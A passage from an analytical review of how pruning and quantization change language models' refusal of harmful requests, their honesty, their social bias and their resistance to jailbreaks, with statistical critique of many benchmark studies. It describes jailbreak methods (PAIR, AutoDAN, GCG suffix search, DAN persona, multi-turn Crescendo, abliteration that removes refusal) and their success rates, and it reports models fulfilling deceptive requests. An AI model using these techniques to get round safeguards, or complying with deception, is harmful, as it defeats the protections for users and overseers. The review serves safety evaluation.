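| Attention sparsity | AdvBench prompts not refused | Predicted from the 225 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21 | – |
| 10% | 16 | 18 |
| 20% | 14 | 16 |
| 30% | 25 | 26 |

The prediction fits surprisingly well. At 20% sparsity, compliance fell by 6.4 points on the 225 tasks and by 0.12 points on AdvBench, but the odds of compliance fell by about a quarter on the first set and a third on the second. Comparing only the point drops would suggest that the improvement did not transfer.

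But the AdvBench counts are equally consistent with pruning having no effect, because a count of 21 varies by four or five through chance alone. There are too few failures on AdvBench to distinguish a change that transfers fully from no change.

This ceiling effect hides improvements and small losses, but not severe losses such as the one Xu and colleagues found in Qwen-2.5-7B with a 4-bit KV cache.

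The refusal rates may be high because models saw AdvBench during training and learned to refuse its particular requests. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) checked this with two statistical tests for memorised text. Neither found evidence that memorisation explains the refusals or their change at 4 bits. Even if models had memorised the requests, this would distort a comparison between a quantized model and its original only if quantization changed how the model handled them.

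Refusal rates on newer test sets can also approach the ceiling. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six current models wrote refusals to between 59.7% and 98.4% of the HarmBench requests it used. Anthropic's Opus 5 had the lowest rate, but a separate filter run by the provider blocked another 34.6% of the requests before the model could finish replying. Someone who runs a compressed model on a laptop has no such filter unless they add one, so the model's own refusal rate is the one to compare.

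Hasan and colleagues also tried an optimised-suffix attack, which succeeded in four of ten attempts on the unpruned model and none of ten on the pruned one. They report a p-value of 0.03, but Fisher's exact test, which is designed for counts this small, gives about 0.09, so the result is suggestive at best. If four successes fell at random among the twenty attempts, all four would land on the same model 8.7% of the time.

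### Equal weakening can look unequal

Whether the loss is measured in percentage points or in odds matters here too, because refusal rates before compression differ between categories. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a set of uncompressed models refused about 95% of requests about violent crime but only 47% of requests for specialised advice. If compression halved the odds of refusal in both categories, the refusal rate would fall by 4.5 points for violent crime and by 16 points for specialised advice.

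The category that loses more safety could differ from one model to another. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) reports that the unmodified Gemma-3-4B refuses 78% of hate requests and 10% of health requests on the benchmark SORRY-Bench, while Gemma-2-9B refuses 96% and 90%. If compression halved the odds of refusal, Gemma-3-4B's refusal rate would fall by 14 points on hate and 5 on health, while Gemma-2-9B's would fall by 4 points on hate and 8 on health. The health figures are rough, since they seem to come from only ten prompts, and Gemma-3-4B refuses 52.5% of a second set of health requests in the same study.

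### Quantization and the multiple-choice test

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, give the most complete category scores for quantized models. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with four quantization methods:

- AWQ, at 4 bits.
- QUIK, at 4 bits, which leaves the most important weights unrounded.
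- QUIP#, at 4 and 2 bits, which first transforms the weights so that none is unusually large, and then rounds small groups of them together.
- AQLM, at 2 bits, which replaces each group of weights with the closest entry in a learned list.

They also tested a copy of Llama that someone had deliberately made unable to refuse through abliteration, a technique that deletes the refusal direction from the model. This copy shows roughly how each test responds when refusal really is damaged.

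The category scores come from SafetyBench, which has 11,435 multiple-choice questions in seven categories. Each prompt contains five worked examples followed by a question, and the option to which the model assigns the highest probability counts as its answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six versions of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Category | Original | Refusal removed | AWQ, 4-bit | QUIK, 4-bit | QUIP#, 4-bit | AQLM, 2-bit |
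|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and morality | 79.4 | 69.7 | 74.4 | 75.3 | 61.7 | 57.3 |
| Illegal activities | 46.4 | 70.5 | 49.0 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 58.0 |
| Mental health | 87.0 | 81.5 | 83.9 | 83.0 | 74.7 | 69.9 |
| Offensiveness | 75.0 | 75.2 | 76.8 | 73.6 | 62.0 | 49.0 |
| Physical health | 83.9 | 76.4 | 78.7 | 80.6 | 58.5 | 59.6 |
| Privacy and property | 84.5 | 79.8 | 81.6 | 78.9 | 64.5 | 62.2 |
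| Unfairness and bias | 68.9 | 68.5 | 68.9 | 70.9 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| Average | 73.9 | 73.9 | 72.5 | 74.6 | 63.3 | 59.8 |

At first sight, the QUIK results are strong evidence against transfer. The score for illegal activities rises by 18.1 points, while the score for privacy and property falls by 5.6. Neither change is visible in the average, which rises by only 0.7 points.

But the scores measure whether a model can recognise the safe option, and a model can do that without refusing harmful requests. The copy without refusal has the same average score as the original and the highest score of all for illegal activities. Yet five linguists judged 37% of its replies to open-ended requests unsafe, compared with 7.4% for the original. Kharinaev and colleagues suggest that looser safety constraints may help a model to reason about ethically difficult topics.

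The QUIK build's category scores also don't track how often it refuses. Its score for illegal activities rose 18 points, but the linguists judged 90.8% of its open-ended replies safe, almost the same as the original's 90.6%.

The original Llama scored far lower on illegal activities than on the other six categories, and this score rose in all five quantized builds, even the 2-bit builds that got worse at almost everything else. This suggests that something specific was lowering the original's score on these questions, and that any disturbance to the weights partly removed it. QUIK had the opposite effect in Mistral-7B, where it lowered the score for illegal activities from 59.8 to 43.5, so neither the category nor the method has a consistent effect on its own.

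A model's knowledge of safety can degrade unevenly under more damaging compression. With 4-bit QUIP#, Llama lost 25 points on physical health and 20 on privacy, but fewer than 5 on unfairness. Part of this unevenness comes from the test format, because a damaged model drifts towards guessing and so loses more in categories where it started with a high score.

Multiple-choice tests can also miss a breakdown that is obvious in ordinary use. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, quantized the small model Qwen3-1.7B to 4 bits with a simple rounding method. Its multiple-choice scores fell by 4.3 points on ethics and 2.6 on social bias, and rose by 3.0 on truthfulness. But in free writing, 42% of its replies to SORRY-Bench were stuck in repetitive loops, up from 3%. A written reply takes hundreds of steps instead of the single step needed to choose an option, so one bad token can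 disrupt the rest of the reply.

That breakdown also makes the refusal figures harder to interpret. The same build's compliance with harmful requests rose from 56.7% to 77.6%, but 42% of its replies were loops, so at least 19.6% of the replies were loops that counted as compliance. Some of the 21-point rise therefore came from replies that would not have helped anyone do harm.

### Requests that call for a refusal

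Kharinaev and colleagues also tested open-ended replies to two sets of requests. One set, XSafety, has 2,800 English prompts, 200 in each of 14 scenarios. Seven scenarios cover kinds of harm, such as crime, insults and physical harm. Six cover ways of manipulating the model, and one covers common-sense safety.

Many of these prompts are vague or harmless enough to answer, so Kharinaev and colleagues built a harder set, OpenSafetyMini. For each prompt, they asked GPT-4o ten times to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it would be to deflect. They dropped prompts that averaged below 50 and then removed poor ones by hand, which left 1,067.

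The language model Gemma 2 27B judged the replies, using separate criteria for each scenario, and agreed with the human labels 92% of the time. This table gives the fall in the share of safe replies, in percentage points:

| Build | XSafety | OpenSafetyMini |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AWQ 4-bit | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, QUIK 4-bit | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, QUIP# 4-bit | 4.5 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AQLM 2-bit | 2.3 | 4.0 |
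| Llama-3.1-8B, QUIP# 2-bit | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| Mistral-7B, AWQ 4-bit | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Mistral-7B, QUIK 4-bit | 7.9 | 8.4 |
| Mistral-7B, QUIP# 4-bit | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Mistral-7B, AQLM 2-bit | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| Mistral-7B, QUIP# 2-bit | 8.0 | 14.7 |

Nine of the ten builds lost more on OpenSafetyMini than on XSafety. Llama under AWQ lost 0.6 points on XSafety, which chance could explain, and 3.6 points on OpenSafetyMini, which chance probably doesn't explain. A tester who used only XSafety would have concluded that this build was unchanged and approved it.

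Dilution explains this gap better than the ceiling effect, which does not explain it because the original Llama gave safe replies to similar shares of XSafety (93.8%) and OpenSafetyMini (93.1%). XSafety has 2.6 times as many prompts, yet removing refusal from Llama reduced its safe replies by about 290 on XSafety and about 320 on OpenSafetyMini. Almost all the prompts for which refusal matters therefore seem to be among the 1,067 that OpenSafetyMini kept. Llama would answer most of the other 1,700 or so safely even without refusal. If AWQ had affected only the prompts in OpenSafetyMini, its 3.6-point loss there would be a 1.4-point loss on XSafety. The remaining difference is small enough to be chance.

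The same problem could affect comparisons between harm categories. Suppose every hate speech prompt in a test calls for a refusal, but only a third of the medical prompts do. A build that loses a tenth of its refusals in both categories will seem to lose three times as much safety on hate speech as on medical prompts. The copy without refusal can help check for this, because it shows how much each category's score depends on refusal.

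Within each model, the five builds rank in the same order of safety on both sets. Some of this agreement is expected, because OpenSafetyMini is drawn from XSafety, but it suggests that an easier test can still identify the worst build while underestimating how unsafe it is.

Replies that stop being safe also don't always become harmful. The linguists labelled replies from four versions of Llama: the original, the copy without refusal, the 4-bit QUIK build and the 2-bit QUIP# build. In the QUIP# build, safe replies fell by 11.8 points, from 90.6% to 78.8%, while unsafe replies rose by 6.1 points. Nearly all of the remainder was gibberish or repetition. The linguists agreed only moderately (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62, where 1 is perfect), so small differences between builds mean little.

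Kharinaev and colleagues report the open-ended results only as totals, which is the main limitation for comparing categories of harm. Their judge labelled every reply under the criteria for its own scenario, so the results would be simple to break down by scenario. With 200 prompts per scenario, that breakdown would directly test whether the loss from quantization differs between categories, which SafetyBench cannot do.

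### Benchmarks with categories, results without them

Researchers have tested quantized models on three other benchmarks that sort requests by kind of harm. Agnihotri and colleagues used SORRY-Bench, *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* used HEx-PHI, and both Xu and colleagues and *Q-resafe* (2025) used HarmBench. Their main results are overall rates. A search found no results by category for weight-quantized models on any of the three benchmarks, although some may exist in an appendix or a data release.

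Even the overall rates are uncertain. Agnihotri and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's compliance rate on SORRY-Bench was 14.7% in the original model, 13.3% at 8 bits, 11.0% under AWQ and 19.0% under simple 4-bit rounding. With 300 prompts, all three changes could be due to chance. In a second experiment on the same model, with 426 prompts and a different judge, compliance rose from 35.9% to 44.1% under 4-bit rounding, which is less likely to be due to chance.

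Publishing the existing replies by category would only partly show where that rise came from. The version of SORRY-Bench that Agnihotri and colleagues used has ten prompts in each of 45 categories, so one changed reply moves a category's rate by 10 points. If 4-bit rounding changed a fifth of the labels, the most that Kaya saw, two of the ten labels in a typical category would change, and the category could easily appear to gain or lose 20 points by chance. Broader groups, such as all requests about crime, would give steadier rates but could hide differences between kinds of crime.

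## Do honesty and fairness degrade along with refusal?

A compressed model's refusal rate is a poor guide to its honesty or fairness, partly because tests of those behaviours give conflicting results. At 4 bits, most measured changes are small. Below 3 bits, one model almost stopped refusing to continue stereotyped articles but still refused nearly every harmful request.

### Requests to deceive

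Agnihotri and colleagues measured refusal in Qwen3-4B with SORRY-Bench and honesty with DeceptionBench, which tests whether a model goes along with requests to deceive, some of them morally ambiguous. They measured ordinary helpfulness with InFoBench, which gives explicit instructions, and WildChat, which contains real users' requests. Each test used 300 prompts, and the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the replies.

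The table compares the original model with the build made by simple 4-bit rounding. The last column, z, is the change divided by its standard error, treating the two sets of replies as independent samples. Chance alone produces a z above 2 or below −2 about once in twenty tests.

| Test | What the rate counts | Original | 4-bit build | Change (points) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptionBench | Deceptive requests fulfilled | 42.7% | 53.7% | +11.0 | 2.7 |
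| SORRY-Bench | Harmful requests fulfilled | 14.7% | 19.0% | +4.3 | 1.4 |
| InFoBench | Instructions followed | 83.3% | 82.3% | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| WildChat | Ordinary requests fulfilled | 66.0% | 57.7% | −8.3 | −2.1 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that quantization damages subtle safety behaviour, such as declining to deceive, more than it damages the refusal of plainly harmful requests, but the results don't establish this difference. Only one of the two rises in unsafe behaviour is statistically significant, yet the gap between them is 6.7 points with a standard error of about 5, so it could easily be due to chance.

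The two rises are also much closer in odds than in percentage points. The odds of compliance grew 1.56-fold on DeceptionBench and 1.36-fold on SORRY-Bench, or 1.41-fold in the team's second SORRY-Bench experiment. The original model already complied with 43% of the deceptive requests, so an equal weakening would produce a larger percentage-point rise on DeceptionBench.

The z-score overstates how certain the rise on DeceptionBench is. The rise is the largest of twelve free-text comparisons (four tests in three formats), and correcting for that raises the p-value from 0.007 to about 0.08. The 8-bit and AWQ builds rose by only 4.3 and 2.7 points. However, all the builds answered the same prompts, so a paired test of the individual replies might be more sensitive.

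Scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, barely changed, from 51.5% to 51.9%. The multiple-choice version that Agnihotri and colleagues used measures whether a model gives true answers a higher probability than false ones. A model that does this can still write a lie when a user asks for one, so this result doesn't conflict with the rise on DeceptionBench.

*Quantized but Deceptive?* (Fu, Long and colleagues, 2025) also found that factual knowledge mostly survives at 4 bits. Llama-3.1-8B correctly judged 97.2% of simple statements as true or false before quantization, 95.1% under AWQ and 96.8% under GPTQ. The main exception was Qwen2.5-14B, whose accuracy on statements of the form "both A and B" fell from 91.8% to 73.7% under AWQ but held steady under GPTQ. At 2 bits, one Llama build fell to 68.5% on simple statements and to chance on negated ones.

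Fu and colleagues then told the models to lie. This often reversed correct answers in the original models as well as in the 4-bit and 2-bit builds, so quantization does not cause the weakness. Even under those instructions, a simple classifier could use activations from the upper layers of Llama-3.1-8B to tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly, both in the original and in its 4-bit AWQ build. If 4-bit rounding does make a model more deceptive, the cause is more likely a change in what the model will write than a loss of knowledge.

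### Broken text that counts as compliance

Compliance with harmful requests rose 21 points in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, but this rise is harder to interpret because 42% of the 4-bit build's replies were incoherent. Agnihotri and colleagues labelled a reply incoherent if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats. When a user asked for an insult, for example, the build kept repeating the word "insinuating" and never produced one. Such a reply contains no refusal, so a judge may count it as compliance.

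From the published totals, the share of coherent replies that complied could be anywhere from 61%, if the judge counted every incoherent reply as compliance, to 100%, if it counted as few of them as the totals allow. For the original model, the range is 55% to 58%. Compliance among coherent replies could therefore have risen by as little as about 3 points or by more than 40. Under AWQ, compliance rose by 3.6 points and incoherent replies by 4.4, so the whole rise in compliance could come from incoherent replies that the judge counted as compliance.

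The build had also lost much of its general ability. It solved 9% of the programming problems in the benchmark HumanEval, down from 41%.

*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) found a similar problem in a test that asks a model to continue an article whose opening states a stereotype. A build of Qwen3.6-27B with 2.79 bits per weight just repeated the opening in 26% of its 800 answers. A Claude judge labelled 55 of these repetitions as endorsements of the stereotype, while a Gemini judge labelled none. Ferrara therefore counted repetitions as neither endorsing nor rejecting the stereotype. Without that rule, the Claude judge's labels would have shown a rise of almost 7 percentage points in endorsements instead of no change.

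### Answers that flip while the bias score stays still

Most studies of bias in compressed models use BBQ, a multiple-choice test about people from different social groups. A typical question describes a man and a woman at an engineering event and asks which one is the engineer. The ambiguous version doesn't include enough information to tell, so the right answer is "unknown".

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, tested three models at five precisions on 12,148 ambiguous BBQ questions, asking each question five times. Among the questions for which the original model never gave a stereotyped answer, the table gives the percentage that received at least one after quantization.

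| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 21.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.6 | 17.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 6.0 |

The damage grows sharply from 4 bits to 3, and perplexity is a poor indicator of it. In Mistral-7B, perplexity rose by only 10% at 3 bits. *UniComp* (2026), a comparison of pruning, quantization and distillation, found that performance tests don't reliably indicate the damage either.

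These percentages include only changes in one direction. At 3 bits, the models gave fewer stereotyped answers to the questions that the original models had answered with stereotypes. Overall, averaged over the three models, stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%, and "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%. Rath and Maliakkal argue that the models lose the ability to withhold judgment and fall back on stereotypes from their initial training.

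Much of the average change could be random guessing. If the 3-bit builds guessed among the three options on 31% of the questions and otherwise answered as the originals did, "unknown" answers would fall by the observed 13 points, and stereotyped answers would rise by about 5 points, compared with the observed 7. Guessing can't fully explain Mistral-7B's results, because more than a third of its answers at 3 bits were stereotyped.

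As with refusals, compression can make some answers biased and others unbiased, and these changes can cancel out in the total score. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compared 50 quantized models with their ten originals on 13 bias datasets. Even where the overall bias score did not change significantly, 13% to 14% of answers flipped between biased and unbiased on BBQ and on a word-association test, and 21% did on FMT10K, a set of multi-turn conversations.

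The 21% is probably too high. Hua and colleagues labeled the conversations with the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. When a graduate student checked its labels on other open-ended datasets, only 64% of the changes it reported were real. The BBQ and word association results are scored without a judge, so they are more dependable.

Quantization flipped 10% to 20% of the answers the original model had been uncertain about, and mostly less than 2% of those it had been confident about. Hua and colleagues also trained models to be less certain before quantizing them, and more answers flipped, which suggests that uncertainty is a cause. Refusals seem to behave similarly, judging by the many labels that changed in Kaya's forced-start tests.

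The flips don't always cancel out within a social group, so a tester who looked only at the total would miss changes for particular groups. Across the quantized versions of Qwen2.5-14B, biased answers on BBQ fell by 10.3% for questions about short people and rose by 7% for questions about men.

A model's bias score may also fall only because it avoids answering more often. Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026), in *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, tested 50 combinations of model and quantization method on the BBQ bias benchmark. Biased answers became rarer in 26 combinations, but in 20 of those the model also chose "unknown" more often on questions whose text gave the answer. In the most extreme case, an 8-bit build of SmolLM2-1.7B gave 15.1 points fewer biased answers and wrongly chose "unknown" 16.0 points more often, while its accuracy hardly changed.

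The wording of the prompt also mattered. Paxton and colleagues used five versions of the instructions, and the change in biased answers went in the same direction under all five in only 14 of the 50 combinations. If the direction were random, about three combinations would agree by chance, so the changes aren't pure noise, but a test with a single prompt will often get the direction wrong.

### Multiple choice against free text

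The same compressed model can look less biased on one form of test and more biased on another. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) quantized Llama-3.1-8B to 3 bits with AWQ. They used RedditBias, which compares the probabilities a model gives to a stereotyped sentence and to its opposite. The original model favoured the stereotyped sentence 73.4% of the time and the quantized model 66.7%. Neutral would be 50%, so the quantized model looked fairer. But on ambiguous BBQ questions, where the model had to write its answer, the bias score rose from 3.8 to 13.0 after quantization.

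Marcuzzi and colleagues traced the apparent improvement to a general loss of confidence. Quantization lowered the probability of both kinds of sentence, which weakened the preference without making the model's written answers fairer. Toxicity also fell, possibly for a related reason. The same 3-bit build produced toxic text about social groups 52.4% of the time when prompted for it, down from 88.9%, but heavily quantized builds also became worse at following instructions and writing useful replies.

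Two multiple-choice versions of BBQ can also measure different things. Rath and Maliakkal had the models write the letter of an option, and the original models chose "unknown" about three quarters of the time. Hua and colleagues instead counted the option whose wording had the highest average probability as the model's answer. Their models almost never chose "unknown" and picked between the two people nearly at random. That version can hardly detect whether compression has stopped a model from answering "unknown", because the original models seldom gave that answer.

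Truthfulness scores also depend on the test format. Fu and colleagues tested a 2-bit build of Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, and one of its multiple-choice scores fell from 58.7 to 51.7. Its written answers were about as truthful as the original model's (59.7% against 60.1%) and more often informative (44.2% against 27.5%). A reply such as "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative, so the build may have scored higher on informativeness only because it declined to answer less often.

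Strong models score near the maximum on BBQ. *StereoTales* (2026) notes that Claude Opus scores 99.7%, but that such models may still express biases when they write freely. Ferrara tested whether compression creates a similar gap between BBQ scores and free writing in Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and Bonsai-27B, a version of the Qwen model that its developer retrained to work with 1-bit weights.

The share of article continuations that challenged, corrected or declined the stereotype stayed within 5 points of the original model's down to 4.0 bits per weight, but fell by 25 to 54 points at 2.8 bits and below. Ferrara tested no builds between 2.8 and 4.0 bits. The table shows two heavily compressed models that kept writing instead of repeating the prompt. The Claude judge labelled the endorsements.

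| Model | Harmful requests refused | "Unknown" on ambiguous BBQ | Articles that endorse the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, original | 99.3% | 95.9% | 7.7% |
| Bonsai-27B, 1-bit | 98.8% | 88.1% | 28.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B, original | 98.6% | 98.7% | 28.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B, 2.2 bits | 93.0% | 100% | 45.1% |

Kadadekar's audit found builds that passed quality checks but failed refusal tests. The 1-bit Bonsai model still refused almost every directly harmful request, but its explicit refusals to continue a stereotyped article fell from 26.1% of its answers to 2.9%. The harmful requests were easy to recognise, so a score near 99% could mask a mild weakening, but is unlikely to mask one of that size. Bonsai's developer also retrained the model, so the training may have caused the change rather than the low precision.

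The result for Gemma depends on the judge. Endorsements rose by 17 points according to the Claude judge and 5 according to the Gemini judge. For the 1-bit model, the two judges' figures were close, at 20 and 17 points.

These rises come from the article test, which is in English. Ferrara also asked the models for advice, stories and posts about social groups in eight languages. In those answers, the 1-bit model's endorsements rose by only 1.8 points, which could be chance. But it complied with loaded requests without itself asserting the stereotype in 33.9% of answers, compared with 25.7% for the original model. Counting only endorsements would miss this increase.

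## Do compressed models resist some jailbreak styles better than others?

When Hasan and colleagues pruned Llama-2, its refusal rate changed far more from one jailbreak template to another than from one kind of harm to another. Quantization also seems to affect jailbreak styles unevenly. In the studies that compare styles, plain requests are often among the most affected, while attacks that use automated search tend to work less well on 4-bit models. This doesn't necessarily mean that 4-bit models refuse more firmly, because a prompt tuned to one model by search can stop working after any small change to that model, and the search itself may work less well on rounded weights.

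### Seven attacks on Vicuna-13B

In 2024, Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis compared seven ways of asking for harmful content on Vicuna-13B, an older open chat model, and on its AWQ and GPTQ builds. Their test set, *HarmLevelBench*, has seven topics with eight questions each, which makes 56 questions. The seven methods are:

- Plain request: the question on its own.
- False context: misleading background before the question.
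- Role play: an imagined scene, which another language model wrote for each question.
- PAP: persuasion, averaged over three kinds of argument.
- PAIR: a second language model rewrites the request, with up to 25 attempts per question.
- AutoDAN: a genetic algorithm that varies human-written jailbreaks.
- GCG: a search for an optimised suffix.

The first four methods produce the same prompts for every model. The last three adapt their prompts to a target model, so the team could either search for prompts using the compressed model (a direct attack) or reuse the prompts found on the original. The team tested the GPTQ model only with reused prompts. This table shows the percentage of attacks that people judged successful.

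| Method | Original | AWQ, direct | AWQ, reused | GPTQ, reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 33.9 | 44.6 | same prompts | 39.3 |
| False context | 30.6 | 28.6 | same prompts | 30.4 |
| Role play | 69.6 | 69.6 | same prompts | 62.5 |
| PAP | 80.4 | 67.3 | same prompts | 73.2 |
| PAIR | 94.6 | 85.7 | 66.1 | 64.3 |
| AutoDAN | 100 | 92.9 | 71.4 | 67.9 |
| GCG | 92.9 | 66.1 | 42.9 | 48.2 |

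The AWQ build answered 25 of the 56 plain requests and the original answered 19. Chance could easily produce that difference (p ≈ 0.25 if the two sets of replies are independent). A paired test would also miss the 5% threshold if the AWQ build had failed to answer just one request that the original answered. A GPT judge that counted only full compliance found 17 such replies from the original and 18 from the AWQ build.

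The success rate fell much more for GCG, which succeeded on 52 questions with the original model and 37 with the AWQ build. That difference has a p-value of about 0.001 and remains significant after correction for seven comparisons. The GPT judge's count of full compliance also fell, from 23 to 15, but chance could explain that smaller change. Among the other methods, only PAP comes close to a clear difference, and its 168 prompts reuse the same 56 questions.

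Belkhiter and colleagues conclude that quantization makes a model more robust to reused attacks and possibly more vulnerable to direct ones. The human labels give little support to the claim about direct attacks, since attack success on the AWQ build rose for only one of the seven methods.

The study also mislabels AWQ as quantization-aware training. AWQ and GPTQ are both post-training methods, which round a finished model's weights without retraining it, so the results don't compare a model that learned to tolerate rounding with one that did not.

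### Why reused attacks fail

PAIR succeeded on 94.6% of questions with the original model, but the same prompts succeeded on only 66.1% with the AWQ build and 64.3% with the GPTQ build. This comparison favours the compressed builds, because PAIR tried up to 25 prompts per question on the original model to find one that worked. The lower rates therefore don't establish that the builds refuse more firmly.

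This effect can be large. If every attempt has an 11% chance of success, a search of 25 attempts would succeed on about 95% of questions. A second model that is just as easy to attack, but whose reactions are independent of the first model's, would comply with only 11% of the winning prompts. A compressed build closely resembles its original, so its rate should be between 11% and 95%, even if compression has not changed how firmly it refuses.

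The pattern across methods fits this explanation. The large drops in success on reuse occurred in the three methods that tune their prompts to a target, and GCG, which searches for an exact string of characters, dropped the most. Role play, which involves no such tuning, had the same success rate on the AWQ build and dropped 7 points on the GPTQ build. *HarmLevelBench* does not test the reverse, where prompts found on a compressed build are reused on the original model. If those prompts also lost about 30 points, the drop on compressed builds would reflect fragile prompts rather than firmer refusal.

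A similar loss occurs when an attacker alters a model's weights instead of its prompt. *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that jailbreaks made this way in a 16-bit model often still work after the model is quantized to 8 bits, but much less often after it is quantized to 4 bits.

When PAIR searched for prompts directly on the AWQ build, its success rate recovered to 85.7%. The remaining difference from the original model is five questions out of 56, which could be chance. The direct result is more relevant for models that people run on their own computers, because an attacker who can download the build can run the search on it. Reused prompts still matter because many people copy jailbreaks that someone else developed on another model.

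### Is the build firmer, or the search weaker?

The fall in GCG's direct success needs another explanation, because that search targeted the compressed model itself. GCG relies on gradients, which estimate how a small change to the input would affect the output, and Agnihotri and colleagues note that the integer arithmetic in their 4-bit model does not provide them. Researchers can work around this, but a poor workaround would make the search less effective without making the model safer. *HarmLevelBench* does not explain how its search handled the AWQ build.

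A larger study, *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025), found the same tendency. It tested 59 small models on 70 harmful questions, using twelve kinds of prompt, including plain requests. For the Qwen2.5 models, it also tested AWQ builds and GPTQ builds at 4 and 8 bits. Quantization made the models slightly more robust, mainly against gradient-based attacks. AWQ reduced the attack success rate by 15.9%, which is about six or seven percentage points if the reduction is relative.

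Wang and colleagues suggest that compressing activations filters out the noise that jailbreaks exploit. This explanation fits poorly with the methods they tested, because AWQ and GPTQ round the weights and normally leave the activations at 16 bits. When Zhang and colleagues rounded the activations in Llama-3.1-8B, compliance with plain harmful requests rose sharply. If compression weakens the search for a working jailbreak prompt, that would explain why the gain in resistance is concentrated in gradient-based attacks.

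A third possibility is that compressed models may resist some jailbreaks because they have lost the ability to follow them. Across their 59 models, Wang and colleagues found that those with better general knowledge complied less with plain harmful requests (a rank correlation of −0.71) but more with Crescendo, an attack that escalates over several turns (+0.54). Some weak models lost track of a complicated attack. MobiLlama-0.5B complied with 53% of plain requests and 1.4% of Crescendo conversations, so its low Crescendo rate is not a sign of good safety training.

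If compression makes a model less able, it could therefore increase compliance with plain requests and reduce it under elaborate attacks. The Vicuna results only partly fit this pattern. Role play requires the model to follow a scene, yet the attack's success rate didn't change on the AWQ build. GCG's success rate fell the most, although its suffixes don't require that kind of understanding. The correlations also compare different models, which vary in training as well as ability, so they may not predict what happens when one model loses a little ability through rounding.

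Compression doesn't give general protection against optimised inputs either. Agnihotri and colleagues found an input that affects a 4-bit build of Qwen3-4B more than the original model. On 426 held-out requests, however, it widened the gap in compliance between the two only from 8.2 to 13.6 points, mostly by making the original refuse more often.

### Severe questions and mild ones

*HarmLevelBench* grades its questions from 1 (minimal harm) to 8 (catastrophic). Against the original model, the simpler attacks succeeded less often on severe questions, while severity made almost no difference to the most complex attacks. Against the AWQ build, the complex attacks also succeeded less often as severity rose. Belkhiter and colleagues take this as a sign that quantized models are more sensitive to severity.

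A ceiling effect could produce the same pattern. AutoDAN succeeded on all 56 questions against the original model, so its success rate could not vary with severity. Once the overall rate falls, as it did for GCG, the failures will tend to be on questions the model was already closest to refusing. A severity pattern could then appear even if quantization had not changed how the model treats severe requests.

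Each level of the scale has only seven questions, so one changed reply moves that level's success rate by 14 percentage points. The study's key describes levels 1 to 4 as legal and ethical. Several topics are built around an ambiguous word, and their lowest-level questions are about things like stopping a computer program or making espresso, so it is unclear what a successful attack on those questions means. To test whether compression affects severe requests differently, researchers would need more questions at each level, all of which call for a refusal.

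### One persona prompt, seven levels of precision

Results for GGUF builds come from Banterhearts, Kadadekar's own project, as Kadadekar states on its home page, *Edge LLM Inference Under Real-World Constraints*. The project's *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026) describes the same 51 combinations of model and format as Kadadekar's audit, with the same largest losses, so the two sources are not independent.

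According to the report, the audit tested each build on 100 AdvBench requests and 120 prompts from a jailbreak test, which matches the total of 220 implied by the audit's refusal scores. The jailbreak test presents 30 harmful requests in four forms: plain, forced start, role play, and a persona prompt called DAN that asks the model to act as an AI without rules. The drops in refusal found by the audit therefore appear to be averages over several styles, and a build's refusal rate could have fallen much more under one style than another.

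*Conclusive Report 134-137* gives the persona results for Llama-3.2-1B at each level:

| Precision | Prompts answered, out of 30 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0 | 0% |
| Q8_0 | 0 | 0% |
| Q6_K | 1 | 3.3% |
| Q5_K_M | 2 | 6.7% |
| Q4_K_M | 0 | 0% |
| Q3_K_S | 10 | 33.3% |
| Q2_K | 21 | 70.0% |

The rise at the two lowest levels is far too large to be chance, while the small changes above them are not distinguishable from zero. The 70% figure probably overstates how often the model gave harmful help, because a keyword search for refusal phrases scored these replies and counted incoherent text as compliance. Banterhearts' *Conclusive Report 134-137* (2026) notes that Q2_K builds often produce incoherent text, and that the keyword search and a language-model judge agreed on only 58% of AdvBench replies at that level.

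The scoring method can greatly affect overall refusal scores. The Q2_K build of Llama-3.2-1B lost 57 points when scored by phrase matching, but no Q2_K build lost more than 16.4 points by the model judge's labels in Kadadekar's audit.

Averaged over four models, compliance rose by 3.6 points for each bit removed under forced starts, 3.0 under plain requests, 2.4 under the DAN persona and 2.1 under role play. The explanation offered for role play is that heavily quantized models can no longer stay in character. However, Mistral-7B already complied with 87% to 100% of jailbreak prompts at Q8_0, so it had little room to get worse, which may have lowered the average increases for the jailbreak styles. With only 30 prompts per form, the differences are too small to rank the styles with confidence.

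### Attacks that take several turns

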